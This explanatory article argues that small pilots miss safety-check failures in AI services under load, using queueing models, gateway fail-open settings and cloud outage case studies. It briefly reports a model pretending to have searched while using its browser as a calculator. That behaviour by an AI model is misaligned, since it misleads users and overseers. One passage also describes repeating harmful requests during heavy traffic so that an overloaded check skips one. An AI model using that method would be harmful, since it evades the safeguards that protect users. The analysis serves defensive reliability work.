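# Why small-scale safety testing of AI deployments misses failures under concurrent load

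## What a pilot measures and what changes under load

An AI deployment is a model together with everything a company puts around it to run it safely. That includes safety checks, which inspect requests, answers or actions and can block them, and often human reviewers for cases that software cannot settle. Before releasing such a system widely, companies usually run a pilot, a limited trial with few users or machines, to find out whether its safety properties hold. A safety property is something that should be true of the system for every request, for example that a safety check screens every answer before the user sees it.

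Every part of a deployment has limited capacity, and a pilot rarely comes near the limit. Engineers describe the difference between a pilot and a wide release in terms of load, the rate at which requests arrive relative to what the system can handle, and concurrency, the number of requests in progress at once. A system can pass every test at low load and break a safety property at high load, even with the same model, checks and kinds of user question.

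### The path of a request

*Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) describes the route a request takes inside Microsoft's cloud. The request enters through a gateway and passes to a load balancer, which looks for a server with free capacity and groups the request with others into a batch. The load balancer also limits how many tokens (word fragments that models read and write) can be pending at once. The model server then computes the answers on graphics processors, keeping a working memory for each request until its answer is complete.

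Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the safety checks around its model Claude Opus 4. These checks are also language models. They read inputs and outputs in real time and block a narrow range of dangerous material, at first only on biological weapons, and they need computing power beyond what the main model uses. Anthropic also runs offline monitors, which examine conversations afterwards. These can take longer and perform better because no user is waiting, but they cannot stop an answer. A real-time check has to be quick, and it needs its own server, where requests can pile up.

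| Stage | What happens there | What users share |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | The service accepts the request | Connections and entry limits |
| Input check | A classifier reads the request and can block it | The classifier's processors and queue |
| Model server | The model computes an answer | Processors, memory, the batch |
| Output check | A classifier reads the answer and can block it | The classifier's processors and queue |
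| Human review | A person decides a doubtful case | The reviewers' working hours |
| Fallback | A substitute takes over from a failed or overloaded part | The substitute's capacity |

Each conversation's text belongs to one user, but users share nearly everything that acts on that text. In a pilot, these shared resources are usually idle when a user needs them.

### More requests, and more of them at once

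"Scale" can mean volume, the total number of requests over a day or a month, or concurrency, the number of requests in progress at the same time. The two are easy to confuse because they normally grow together. If ten million requests arrived strictly one after another, each would be another draw from the same distribution, so a behaviour that occurs once in a million conversations would turn up about ten times. Requests that are in progress together also slow one another down or interfere with one another, and a larger sample shows these effects only if it is taken under load.

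For volume, the statistics are simple. Suppose a pilot runs 10,000 conversations and none of them fails. If each conversation fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of *n* conversations without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that brings this chance down to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3, and for small *p* this gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

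Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 10,000 clean conversations the bound is 0.03%, so at 10 million conversations a day the pilot cannot rule out 3,000 daily failures, though the true number may be zero. To lower the bound to one failure a day, the developers would need 30 million clean conversations, which is three days of full traffic.

According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to evidence on drug safety, regulators rely on this rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial, and it also works for subgroups. If only 200 of the 10,000 pilot conversations took place while the service was busy, the bound for a busy service is 3/200, or 1.5%. If none did, the pilot gives no bound for a busy service.

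Researchers have made progress on the problem of query volume. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) gives the basic formula, in which expected failures equal the number of queries times the failure probability per query. The hard part is estimating that probability when it is very small.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal et al., 2026) put 313 harmful requests to several models 10,000 times each. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests, compared with 1.6% when it answered each request once. To need fewer samples, the paper also samples from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and reweights the results, which lets it estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) extrapolates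 from the riskiest queries in a small test set. When it extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, its forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of the misuse cases. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) estimates probabilities from as few as 200 evaluations, using only the model's answers. However, these probabilities refer to an artificial distribution of prompts, and the paper warns against reading them as rates in real use.

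Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI use an unreleased model to replay recent user conversations and count how often it misbehaves (*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, 2026). OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the lowest rate the method can measure at about one in 200,000 messages.

In all this work, the failure probability is calculated for a given model and input text, without accounting for the load on the service.

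### Unchanged conditions

The rule of three assumes that *p* stays constant. People who certify machines know this condition well, because they often want to count past operation as evidence of safety. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), which deals with autonomous vehicles, accepts a constant failure rate only for a finalised vehicle in unchanging surroundings. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) treats even the same car in the same city as a new case when the season changes. A surge of users similarly changes the conditions the software runs in without changing the software itself.

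*Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (2015) reviews the operating record of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that went into use in 1982. One of its failures is similar to a failure under load. It occurred only when operators entered a particular sequence of keystrokes quickly, and they needed some practice before they could type fast enough to trigger it. The defect was there from the start, but months of clean operation by slower typists gave very little evidence about it because they never typed fast enough to set it off.

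There is some direct evidence that the environment an AI model runs in can matter more than its inputs. The worst forecast by Williams and colleagues was for what they call calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 and found 35.2 after release, 21 times as many. Most of that error came from differences between the test and production environments, and much less came from changes in what users wrote. They estimate that with a faithful test environment, their largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. They suspect a mismatch in the software that ran the model, so the case doesn't prove anything about load, but it does show that a difference in environment alone can make a predicted rate far too low. They also note that unexpected tool failures often induce misaligned behaviour. An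 overloaded service produces more of these failures, so load could change what the model does as well as how fast it responds.

Under concurrent load, the trials are also no longer independent. Requests that arrive in the same busy minute share a queue and tend to fail together. The average failure rate over a month can look acceptable even when nearly all the failures fall within a few hours.

### Why waiting grows so steeply

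Queueing theory gives a first estimate of how load affects response time. In its simplest model, requests arrive at random at an average rate *a*, and a single server handles them one at a time, in order, at an average rate *m*. Service times also vary at random. The share of time the server is busy, called its utilisation, is *a*/*m*. As long as *a* is below *m*, a request spends an average of 1/(*m* − *a*) in the system, including waiting time.

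The mean doesn't show how slow the slow requests are, so the full distribution of response times is more useful. *CS 547 Lecture 13*, a University of Wisconsin course text by Myers, derives this distribution. A request that arrives when *n* others are in the system can leave only after *n* + 1 completions. Averaging over all possible values of *n* gives exp(−(*m* − *a*)*t*) as the probability that a request takes longer than *t*.

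The average concurrency, or number of requests in progress, equals the arrival rate times the mean time each request spends in the system (Little's law). This holds for almost any stable system, whatever the pattern of arrivals.

Suppose an output check can handle 100 answers a second, and its verdict is useful only if it comes within 200 milliseconds.

| Answers arriving per second | Utilisation | Mean time | Average number in progress | Share slower than 200 ms |
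|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 10.5 ms | 0.05 | 0.0000006% |
| 50 | 50% | 20 ms | 1 | 0.005% |
| 80 | 80% | 50 ms | 4 | 1.8% |
| 90 | 90% | 100 ms | 9 | 13.5% |
| 95 | 95% | 200 ms | 19 | 37% |
| 99 | 99% | 1,000 ms | 99 | 82% |

The mean time rises steeply because it doubles each time the spare capacity, *m* − *a*, halves. Random arrivals bunch, and only spare capacity can clear the backlog each bunch leaves. Clearing ten extra answers takes the check about a fifth of a second at 50% utilisation but two seconds at 95%, by which time the next bunch has probably arrived.

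As utilisation rises, the share of very slow requests grows much faster than the mean response time because that share depends exponentially on spare capacity. Between 50% and 80% utilisation, the mean rises 2.5-fold, from 20 to 50 milliseconds, which an operator might well ignore. The share of requests that take longer than 200 milliseconds rises about 400-fold. An operator who watches only averages will miss the point at which the check starts to fail.

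Real services run many servers in parallel, which shortens waits at a given utilisation, but their traffic comes in larger bursts than the model allows, which lengthens them. The figures in the table therefore illustrate the shape of the curve and are not a forecast for any particular service. Data from Microsoft are consistent with the model. Ranganathan and colleagues report that the number of tokens their service generated grew 1.27-fold between April and June 2025. The median time to the first token of an answer rose from 0.09 to 0.10 seconds, while the 75th percentile rose from 0.21 to 0.27. Other things may have changed in those three months, and they give no figures for the slowest 1%, where the model would predict the largest increase.

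Little's law also implies that slower answers increase the number of requests in progress, even if requests arrive at the same rate. If 100 requests arrive per second and each takes 20 seconds to answer, 2,000 are in progress at once. If answers slow to 30 seconds, 3,000 are in progress, and each uses memory on the model server.

### When a verdict comes too late

A timeout is the longest time a component waits for a reply before it gives up. In one of Microsoft's cases, the front end gave up on long-running requests and sent users an error, although the servers behind it later finished the work. Of the 156 serious incidents that Ranganathan and colleagues classified, about 60% were failures of the model server, and timeouts made up about 40% of those. They studied reliability and do not report whether any safety check lapsed. They do mention that speech models occasionally produced malformed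 output under load, so load can affect the content of an answer as well as delay it.

Designers must decide in advance what a system does with a request when its safety check does not finish in time. A system fails open if it lets the request through without a verdict, as Microsoft's Azure content filter does when it times out. It fails closed if it blocks the request, as a coding agent does when it refuses to run a command until a check has approved it.

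The table shows the effect of this choice. If the output check has a timeout of 200 milliseconds and fails open, a pilot handling five answers a second would let one unscreened answer reach a user about every 400 days, and would almost certainly end without one. At 80 answers a second, kept up all day, about 127,000 unscreened answers would reach users each day, or somewhat fewer if the check drops late answers from its queue and so frees capacity for others. Check coverage, the share of requests for which a safety check returns a verdict before the answer or action goes ahead, would fall from practically 100% to 98.2%. The safety property would no longer hold, even though the check would be as accurate as it was in the pilot.

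If the same check fails closed, the property still holds, but 1.8% of users get an error instead of an answer. Many of them will try again, and their retries add to the load, which is how retry storms start.

A fallback avoids this choice by substituting another model, setting or procedure when the normal one is unavailable or overloaded. Microsoft's engineers send traffic to another region when one region degrades, and found that a larger share of requests then succeeded. The fallback can also be a person. Waymo's robotaxis send requests to remote staff when it is unclear how to proceed, and during the San Francisco blackout of December 2025 they sent too many at once.

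## Failures that appear only above a certain size

The output check in the queueing example had a fixed capacity, and every answer required the same amount of work. In many large systems, the work per request also grows as the company adds machines or users, so total work rises faster than traffic. Other systems have a hard limit, such as a maximum number of connections, which has no effect until the system reaches it. A small copy of such a system can run so far below the point of failure that testing it doesn't reveal the problem.

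### OpenAI's outage of December 2024

On 11 December 2024, ChatGPT, OpenAI's interface for developers and the video generator Sora were degraded or unavailable for more than four hours. OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* (2024) traces the outage to a new telemetry service, which engineers had introduced to collect measurements from machines and make their systems more reliable.

OpenAI runs hundreds of clusters, which are groups of machines (nodes) managed by a program called Kubernetes. Each cluster has a data plane, which does the work users ask for, and a control plane, which administers the cluster and takes instructions through its API servers. The new service's configuration made every node send resource-intensive requests to the API servers, and these requests used more resources in larger clusters. In the largest clusters, thousands of nodes sent them at once and the control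 plane went down.

The engineers had tested the service on a staging cluster the day before, and it worked as expected, but that cluster was too small for the service to overload its API servers. They had also checked how much processor time and memory the service used in every cluster, including the large ones, because they worried that it would take resources from running services. Nobody estimated the load on the API servers.

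Caching then delayed the symptoms. Services find one another through DNS, a directory of addresses, and in OpenAI's clusters DNS needed the control plane. Each node kept a cache of recent addresses, so services kept working after the control plane failed, until the cached addresses expired over about 20 minutes. The rollout to all clusters ran from 2:51 to 3:20 p.m., and the first alerts came at 3:13, 22 minutes after it began. The rollout procedure relied on the health of the services, which still looked good, and included too little monitoring of the clusters. Once the caches were empty, the extra lookups put still more load on the control plane.

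The engineers knew the cause by 3:16, after three minutes of diagnosis. They needed the control plane to remove the telemetry service, but its API servers were too overloaded to accept the command. The engineers simultaneously shrank clusters to reduce the load, blocked network access to the administrative interface and added API server capacity. The first cluster recovered at 4:36 and the last at 7:38, more than four hours after the diagnosis. In some clusters, many services tried to download what they needed at once and hit resource limits again.

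### The arithmetic of *n* squared

OpenAI doesn't say exactly how much work each request takes. The simplest assumption is that the work is proportional to *n*, the number of nodes, as it would be if every node asked for a list of all the others. If each node makes one request, the total work is then proportional to *n*². A staging cluster of 20 nodes produces 400 units of work, and a production cluster of 2,000 produces 4 million. An engineer who measured 400 units in staging and multiplied by 100, because production has 100 times as many nodes, would expect 40,000 units, a hundredth of the production load.

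Waiting times make the warning later still. Suppose the API servers can handle a million units in a given interval, so that they saturate at 1,000 nodes. The simple queueing model from the previous section then gives these response times:

| Nodes | Units of work | Utilisation | Mean response time, relative to an idle server |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 400 | 0.04% | 1.0 |
| 500 | 250,000 | 25% | 1.3 |
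| 700 | 490,000 | 49% | 2.0 |
| 900 | 810,000 | 81% | 5.3 |
| 950 | 902,500 | 90% | 10.3 |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 100% | grows without limit |

Even a test at half the critical size would show response times only a third longer than on an idle server. However, two small tests can reveal the pattern if somebody measures the load on the API servers. Going from 20 nodes to 40 quadruples that load, whereas it would only double if each call took the same amount of work at both sizes.

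### A thread for every other server

An outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, on 25 November 2020 involved a hard limit. Many other AWS services depend on Kinesis, which processes streams of data. Its front end consists of many thousands of servers, which route incoming data to the machines that process it. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon Kinesis Event in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1) Region* (2020), each front-end server kept a separate thread (a sequence of instructions that the operating system schedules independently) for each of the others.

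Each server ran one thread for every other server in the fleet, so in a fleet of *n* servers, each had *n* − 1 of these threads. The operating system capped the number of threads on each server, not the fleet's total of *n*(*n* − 1). Every server that AWS added put one more thread on all the existing servers, so they all approached the cap together. Spare servers protect a service when a few machines fail, but they don't help when the whole fleet crosses the same limit.

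That morning AWS finished adding what it calls a relatively small amount of capacity at 3:47. Existing servers needed up to an hour to detect the new ones and open threads to them, and the first alarms came at 5:15. The servers could no longer complete their routing tables, so they could not pass requests on. Engineers suspected the new capacity and began to remove it, but they saw so many different errors that they couldn't separate causes from side effects, and for a time they mainly suspected a memory shortage. They confirmed the cause at 9:39.

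To recover, AWS had to restart the entire front end. A restarting server rebuilds its routing table with the same resources it uses to handle requests, so AWS could bring back only a few hundred servers an hour without overloading them. Kinesis was back to normal at 10:23 p.m., 17 hours after the first alarms. Recovery can outlast the original fault by many hours, as it also did in the AWS outage of October 2025.

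The failure spread to services that seemed to depend little on Kinesis. Cognito, which handles logins for customers' applications, used Kinesis only to analyse usage, and stored the data locally whenever Kinesis was unavailable. This worked for short interruptions, but during this longer one a latent bug made Cognito's web servers block on the stored data, and people could not log in. CloudWatch, AWS's monitoring service, failed to process the vast majority of its metrics, and its alarms switched to an "insufficient data" state. An AI company that relied on such alarms to notice a fall in check coverage might have had no warning for most of the day.

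AWS moved to fewer, larger servers, which reduced the number of threads on each. It also sped up a plan to divide the front end into separate cells, each small enough to stay within sizes its engineers had already tested. This design reduces the need to test at full production size, which is often impractical.

### Bugs that a 100-node test misses

Researchers call defects of this kind scalability bugs. The defect is present in deployments of every size, but its symptoms appear only in large ones. *Scalability Bugs* (Leesatapornwongsa, Stuardo et al., 2017) examines 38 of them in widely used systems for storing and processing data.

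The main example is Cassandra, a database that spreads its data over many machines. The machines exchange short status messages, and a machine that receives no recent news of another marks it as dead. When machines join or leave, the rest recalculate which machines hold which data, and in one version this work grew roughly with the cube of the number of machines. A customer could add 50 machines to a cluster of 50 without trouble. Adding 200 to a cluster of 200 makes the final cluster four times as large, so the calculation takes about 4³ = 64 times as much work. The machines fell behind on their status messages and marked healthy machines as dead, so users lost access to some of the data.

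After the developers fixed the bug, the same symptom returned three times. First, a new feature divided each machine into as many as 256 virtual ones, which enlarged the calculation again. Later, a change meant to let tasks run in parallel introduced a lock that delayed the status messages. Then a customer started a cluster of more than 500 machines from scratch, which ran code that gradual growth never reaches. The researchers reproduced three of the four bugs at 256 nodes, and two of those three had shown no symptoms at 128.

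Analysis of the design had not predicted these failures. Cassandra's method of detecting dead machines scales well in theory, but the analysis left out the time needed to process a message, which ranged from a millisecond to four seconds. Testing at full size is also expensive. A Hadoop developer quoted in the paper said that running a thousand-node cluster costs thousands of dollars an hour.

### Hundreds of nodes on one machine

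*ScaleCheck* (Stuardo, Leesatapornwongsa and colleagues, 2019) extended the collection to 55 bugs and introduced a way to find them with fewer computing resources. In 52 of the 55, the cause was a loop that repeats more often as the system grows. Of those loops, 12 were in code that handles ordinary user requests, and 40 were in operations such as adding machines, moving data between them or recovering from a failure. A pilot that sends realistic user requests to a stable cluster would not run most of this code.

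In this method, a program enlarges a small cluster step by step to about 30 nodes and records which lists in memory grow with it. The program then searches the code for loops over those lists, and developers write tests that exercise the loops.

To run these tests at full size, the researchers packed hundreds of nodes onto one computer. Simple copies work up to about 50 nodes, but beyond that, delays from switching between them distort the results. The researchers raised the limit to about 130 by running all the nodes as one program with shared queues and a simulated network. At that point the nodes were competing for processor time, so each ran slower than it would on its own machine. To fix this, the researchers ran the processor-intensive calculations once in advance and recorded their inputs, results and durations. During the test, a node that reaches one of these calculations sleeps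 for the recorded time and then uses the recorded result. This keeps the timing realistic and leaves the processor free for other nodes, so a 16-core computer can emulate up to 512 of them.

For one Cassandra bug, a real cluster of 256 nodes wrongly marked machines as dead about 2,000 times. Emulation without recorded durations produced 21,000 such errors, while emulation with recorded durations came close to the real count. The second method reproduced all ten known bugs that the researchers tried. One appeared at 64 nodes, two at 128, five at 256 and two only at 512, so a 128-node test would have missed seven of the ten. The method also found four new bugs, including one in the Hadoop file system that developers had been looking for over four weeks.

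Even with emulation, developers have to decide what to test and write a test for each suspicious loop. The researchers had covered 57 of the 131 in Cassandra. In *Evaluating Scalability Bottlenecks by Workload Extrapolation*, Shi, Gan and Wang avoid running all the nodes by recording the work one node receives in small runs and calculating what it would receive in a large system. This method assumes that large systems repeat the behavior of small ones, which was not true of the Cassandra cluster that started from scratch.

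ScaleCheck also emulates only growth in the number of machines. The largest study so far suggests that most scalability faults depend on other kinds of growth. *Understanding and Detecting Scalability Faults in Large-Scale Distributed Systems* (Zhu, Ayinmode and colleagues, 2026) identified 444 scalability faults in ten systems. Of these, 176 required growth in the amount of stored data, 154 in the load, 98 in the number of machines and 16 in the number of simultaneous failures. A pilot with as many machines as production but few users could therefore still miss the 154 faults that depend on load.

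One of the faults shows how load alone can exhaust a hard limit. A Hadoop encryption component opened a new connection for every request and kept it open for ten seconds by default. By Little's law, the number of open connections is about ten times the number of requests per second. If the operating system allows 1,024 connections, the component works in a pilot with five requests a second, which keeps about 50 open. It still works at 100 requests a second, with about 1,000 open, but starts to fail at 103.

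Zhu and colleagues built ScaleLens, a tool that looks for code that repeats more often as a system grows, without needing a large system. It runs on one machine and counts how often each piece of code repeats while a script gradually increases, say, the number of tables in a database. It flags code whose count rises and which also does something risky, such as holding a lock or using memory without a limit. On 55 known faults, it fully diagnosed 36, whereas ScaleCheck's search program found the relevant loop in only 9. ScaleLens is weakest on concurrency. All 17 faults it missed involved several threads running at once, and its designers had already excluded race conditions, where an error depends on two operations overlapping.

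### The case for small tests

Researchers selected the bugs in all of these collections because size mattered, so the collections can't show how common such bugs are. *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Yuan, Luo and colleagues, 2014) instead uses a random sample of 198 serious failures that users had reported in five systems of the same kind, including Cassandra and two parts of Hadoop. Many had occurred on large production clusters, yet three machines were enough to reproduce 98% of the 198 failures, and two were enough for 84%. Among the 48 catastrophic failures, which affected all or most users, the figures were 98% and 86%. Only one of the 198 needed ten machines or more.

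In 92% of the catastrophic failures, the software detected a non-fatal error and then handled it wrongly. Simple tests of the error-handling code could have caught the fault in 58% of the catastrophic failures. In one case, a cluster of 4,000 machines hung after its central manager restarted, because the code for that situation contained only a log message and the comment "TODO". A test that ran this code once, on a handful of machines, would have exposed the omission.

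This is strong evidence that tests below full size can find serious failures, but it has limits. Yuan and colleagues examined how many machines it takes to reproduce a failure once its trigger is known, and finding the trigger beforehand is harder. Of the failures that required several events, 88% depended on the order of those events. The researchers also accept that failures are more likely to appear on large clusters, where workloads and faults are more varied. Finally, they measured size in machines, not in requests or stored data.

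The sample may also underrepresent failures like those at OpenAI and AWS. It came from databases of software bugs, where users seldom report configuration mistakes, and a configuration caused OpenAI's outage. Only 12 of the 198 failures showed up as severe slowdowns and 5 as resource leaks or exhaustion. The one failure that needed many machines does resemble the Kinesis outage. In that failure, more than 1,024 clients connected to the Redis database at the same time, which exceeded an operating-system limit. The software did not handle the resulting error properly, and the whole cluster hung.

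The triggers of the two outages depended on size, but much of the damage came from behaviour that engineers could have tested on a small system. OpenAI could have overloaded the API servers of a small cluster and learned within half an hour that services fail when the address cache expires and that the overload also locks engineers out. After the outage, it planned emergency access for engineers and tests in which the data plane has to run without the control plane. At AWS, a test that cut Cognito off from Kinesis for several hours might have revealed the bug that blocked logins. Testers can also lower a hard limit until a small system reaches it. With a cap of 20 threads, a fleet of 25 servers would fail much as Kinesis did.

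Part of the problem is therefore that a test of any size can miss important code paths. In an AI deployment, these include the paths that run when a safety check returns no verdict. A pilot with idle servers hardly ever reaches them, but a tester can do so with a single user by switching off the check. This test can't show how much traffic it takes to make the check fail, or how many other parts will be failing at the same time.

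### Capacity and timeouts in AI services

The best figures for AI services come from the Microsoft study. Ranganathan and colleagues found that exhausted resources accounted for 29% of the model-server failures. Exhausted resources and the timeouts described earlier together account for about 65 of the 156 serious incidents, or 42%.

Not all of those were overloads, since a long request can time out on a quiet server. Adding capacity was the first effective remedy in only 15 incidents, just under 10%, which suggests a lower figure. But this probably undercounts overloads. Engineers can also relieve them by redirecting traffic or changing how the server groups requests, and in 48% of incidents they took no action beyond monitoring. The share due to load could reasonably lie anywhere between this lower figure and the earlier one. The study covers three months at one company and doesn't record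 the load at which each incident began, so it can't show how many a pilot would have missed.

In one case the study describes in detail, a burst of traffic saturated the servers for image and reasoning models. Some requests also had unusually high sampling settings, which overloaded the servers further, and users got errors and timeouts. The engineers capped the amount of pending work, restricted the sampling settings and limited how much each client could send.

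## Safety checks that run out of time and are skipped

The overloads at OpenAI and AWS were hard to miss because services stopped working. An overloaded safety check that fails open is easier to miss because users still get their answers, perhaps a little late, even though some have not been screened.

### From a full queue to a success code

The output check in the queueing example handles 100 answers a second and has a timeout of 200 milliseconds. The gateway starts a timer when it sends an answer to the check. When 95 answers arrive every second, the timer can run out while the check is still working through earlier answers. The gateway then has no verdict and applies the rule its designers chose for that case. If the rule is to fail open, the gateway sends the answer to the user with HTTP status 200, the ordinary code for success. The check may still produce a verdict a moment later,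 but the gateway is no longer waiting for it.

Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes how Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's service for running OpenAI's models, responds when a safety check is skipped. Its filter uses classifiers to check prompts and answers for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. If the filter is down or cannot finish in time, "your request still completes without content filtering". The response has status 200 and a normal finish reason, like an answer that passed the filter, but its `content_filter_results` field contains an error object with the message "The contents are not filtered".

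Microsoft advises developers to check for this object. An application that does so can withhold the unscreened answer, so the system as a whole fails closed even though the filter fails open. An application that checks only the status code and finish reason will treat an unscreened answer as a screened one. Safety therefore depends on code that each customer writes. Developers can test that code with a single mock response containing the error.

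The rule already appeared in Microsoft's *Content filtering*, a 2024 version of the page, and in Microsoft's 2025 page for its Foundry models. Both older pages spell the error field `content_filter_result`, without the final "s", so a developer who copied the old example should confirm which name the service now returns. Microsoft's current page omits the filter's time limit and how often the filter misses it, so customers who want to know what share of their traffic was checked have to count the error objects themselves.

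### Text that appears before its verdict

Many applications stream an answer, showing each word as the model produces it. By default, Azure holds streamed text in a buffer, screens it and releases it in chunks. The 2024 page also describes an asynchronous filter, which Microsoft offered to approved customers as a preview. Users see the text immediately while this filter checks it. If the filter finds a violation, it stops the stream. Microsoft guarantees that the filter will signal the violation within about 1,000 characters of the offending text.

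A thousand characters is roughly 170 words, enough for a short set of instructions. An application can remove the text from the screen later, but the user may already have read or copied it. In this mode, check coverage in the strict sense is zero even on an idle service, because the text always appears before the verdict. A pilot would reveal this delay if someone looked for it.

Hadrian's *Guardrails*, the manual for a gateway that connects applications to AI models, describes a longer delay. "Guardrail" is a common industry term for a safety check. By default, Hadrian checks streamed answers only after the stream has ended. Operators can have it check about every 100 tokens or after every chunk, but this slows the answers.

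### How much protection is lost

Suppose the check catches 95% of harmful requests when it has time to finish, and lets requests through when it doesn't. The queueing formula from the first section gives the share of requests that go unchecked. Multiplying the remaining share by 95% gives the real catch rate.

| Requests per second | Share skipped | Harmful requests caught | Missed out of 1,000 harmful requests |
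|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0000015% | 95% | 50 |
| 70 | 0.25% | 94.8% | 52 |
| 80 | 1.8% | 93% | 67 |
| 90 | 13.5% | 82% | 179 |
| 95 | 37% | 60% | 400 |

The number of harmful requests that get through barely changes between 10 and 70 requests a second, then rises almost eightfold between 70 and 95. An evaluation that counts only requests that received a verdict from the safety check would report 95% in every row.

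Daily averages hide the problem too. If the service receives 50 requests a second for 22 hours and 95 a second for the other two, an average of about 54, the check skips 5.4% of the day's requests. That is about 250,000 out of 4.6 million, nearly all of them in the two busy hours. At a steady 54 requests a second, the check would skip about 0.01%.

An attacker can exploit skipped checks by repeating a request. At 95 requests a second, someone who sends the same harmful request five times, far enough apart for the attempts to be independent, has a 90% chance that at least one goes unscreened. This requires heavy traffic but no clever prompt, and the attacker could help create that traffic by sending extra requests.

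These figures rest on the simplifications of the queueing model, such as its single server and random arrivals. Two further assumptions matter more.

The first is that the check keeps working on requests after the gateway has given up on them. At 95 requests a second, this wastes more than a third of its work. If it instead discarded any request that had already waited 200 milliseconds when its turn came, the share of requests skipped would fall from 37% to about 5%, and at 90 requests a second from 13.5% to about 3%. The difference is greater when a surge exceeds capacity. At 120 requests a second, the backlog grows by 20 every second, so after about a second a new request has to wait longer than the timeout. From then until the surge ends, a check that never discards requests finishes almost none of them in time, while one that discards stale requests would still screen about 69%.

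A longer timeout helps only when requests arrive more slowly than the check can process them. With a one-second timeout, 0.7% of requests would go unchecked at 95 requests a second. At 120 a second, the backlog would push the wait past one second in about five seconds.

The second assumption is that harmful requests take as long to check as any others. Suppose they are rare but each takes an extra 100 milliseconds, perhaps because the harmful part sits inside a long document. That leaves only 100 of the 200 milliseconds for waiting and ordinary processing. The check would skip 5% of harmful requests at 70 requests a second, 37% at 90 and 61% at 95, so the real catch rate would be 90%, 60% and 37%. Coverage across all traffic would still be 86.5% at 90 requests a second, because harmful requests are too few to affect the average. An operator would need coverage figures by length or type of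 request to see the difference.

### Latency measured on a production check

Few developers publish how their safety checks respond to load. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes how load affects a check that Uber runs on its customer-facing agents. A language model reads each request and each final answer, then returns a single token to allow or block it. Uber wants 90% of these calls to finish within 100 milliseconds.

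The engineers measured the check on one processor at 5 to 50 requests a second. The median stayed between 19 and 25 milliseconds, and the 90th percentile stayed near 60, well within the target. The 99th percentile rose from 77 to 104 milliseconds, passing 100 at 30 requests a second. If a gateway cut off this check at 100 milliseconds and failed open, it would skip about one call in a hundred at that rate, even though the check would still meet its official target.

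A 1% chance of skipping each check adds up when a task needs many checks. A single exchange needs two, one for the request and one for the answer, so if the delays were independent, about 2% of exchanges would miss at least one. For an agent that takes 50 actions and needs a check on each, the figure would be 39%. Uber's check does not inspect these intermediate actions, but coding agents often have checks that do.

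The measured curve is much flatter than the simple model's. In the model, every percentile of response time at 65% utilisation is nearly three times its value on an idle server. Uber's processor stayed below 65% utilisation, and its 99th-percentile response time rose by only 36%. This is partly because the design makes the work small and predictable. About 93% of the input is a fixed set of instructions, which the server processes once and reuses. The system also rejects the longest prompts, 2.1% of production traffic, before they reach the processor, so they can't delay the others. The results are good evidence that a well-designed check can stay fast within its planned range, but they don't cover utilisation above 65%, where queues grow fastest, and they leave out delays in the network and the application.

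A tight time limit can also weaken protection even when no check times out, because it can rule out slower models that catch more attacks. One model Uber's engineers tested let through 7% of a set of adversarial requests and had a median response time of 150 milliseconds. They chose one that let through 15% and had a median of 95 milliseconds. The slower model exceeded their time limit, though speed was not the only reason for the choice, since the faster model also blocked fewer legitimate requests.

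Pal and colleagues also built a test set that offers some evidence on whether harmful requests take longer to check. Messages that attach a harmful instruction to a legitimate request had a median length of 37 words, compared with 17 for harmless messages and 14 for plain attacks. The extra delay in the earlier calculation is therefore realistic for only some kinds of attack.

### What gateways do without a verdict

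Microsoft chose the rule for its customers, but many gateways let the operator choose. *Guardrail Behavior*, part of the manual for the AISIX gateway, describes a setting called `fail_open`, which applies when a check times out, cannot be reached or refuses a call because it has too many. Before version 0.11.0, the default was to let the request through unscreened, but now it is to block the request. An operator who had never set `fail_open` would get the new behaviour after upgrading, and might not notice until a check timed out.

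When AISIX fails open, it records the reason with the request, for example a timeout at a named provider, and adds one to a counter. Operators can use this to see when coverage falls and to set an alarm. But the record has gaps. AISIX never checks uploaded files, whatever the operator has configured, and the log does not mark them as unchecked. A separate setting can release streamed answers that are too large for the buffer, and the gateway does not count these as skipped checks. The manual warns that an empty field in the record does not prove that the gateway screened everything.

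Hadrian blocks by default and has separate settings for timeouts and errors. In the manual's complete sample configuration, it blocks a request if the input check times out after one second, but logs the problem and allows the request if the check returns an error. An overloaded check that still accepts every request becomes slow and times out, so these settings would block the request. If the check sheds load instead, it returns an error at once, and the same settings would allow the request. An operator who tested only a slow check would miss that an overloaded one can let requests through.

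A third possibility is to return a default verdict, a fixed value that the rest of the system treats as a real result. A failure at Cloudflare on 18 November 2025 showed the risk of doing this. Cloudflare's bot detection scores each request by how likely it is to come from a person. According to the company's report, a change to database permissions doubled the size of a file that the bot detection used, and the file then exceeded a fixed limit on its number of features. Cloudflare's newer proxy software crashed and returned errors to visitors, while the older software kept running but gave every request a score of zero.

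Low scores indicate bots, so customers who had told Cloudflare to block bots turned away many real people. Customers whose rules did not use the score noticed nothing. If a harm classifier returned zero by default, and zero meant harmless, every answer would pass and be logged as checked. A default verdict is harder to detect than a missing one, unless the system marks it as a default.

A faulty file, not a surge of users, triggered the failure at Cloudflare, but the system still hit a hard limit it had not reached before, like the thread cap at AWS.

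### The case for each choice

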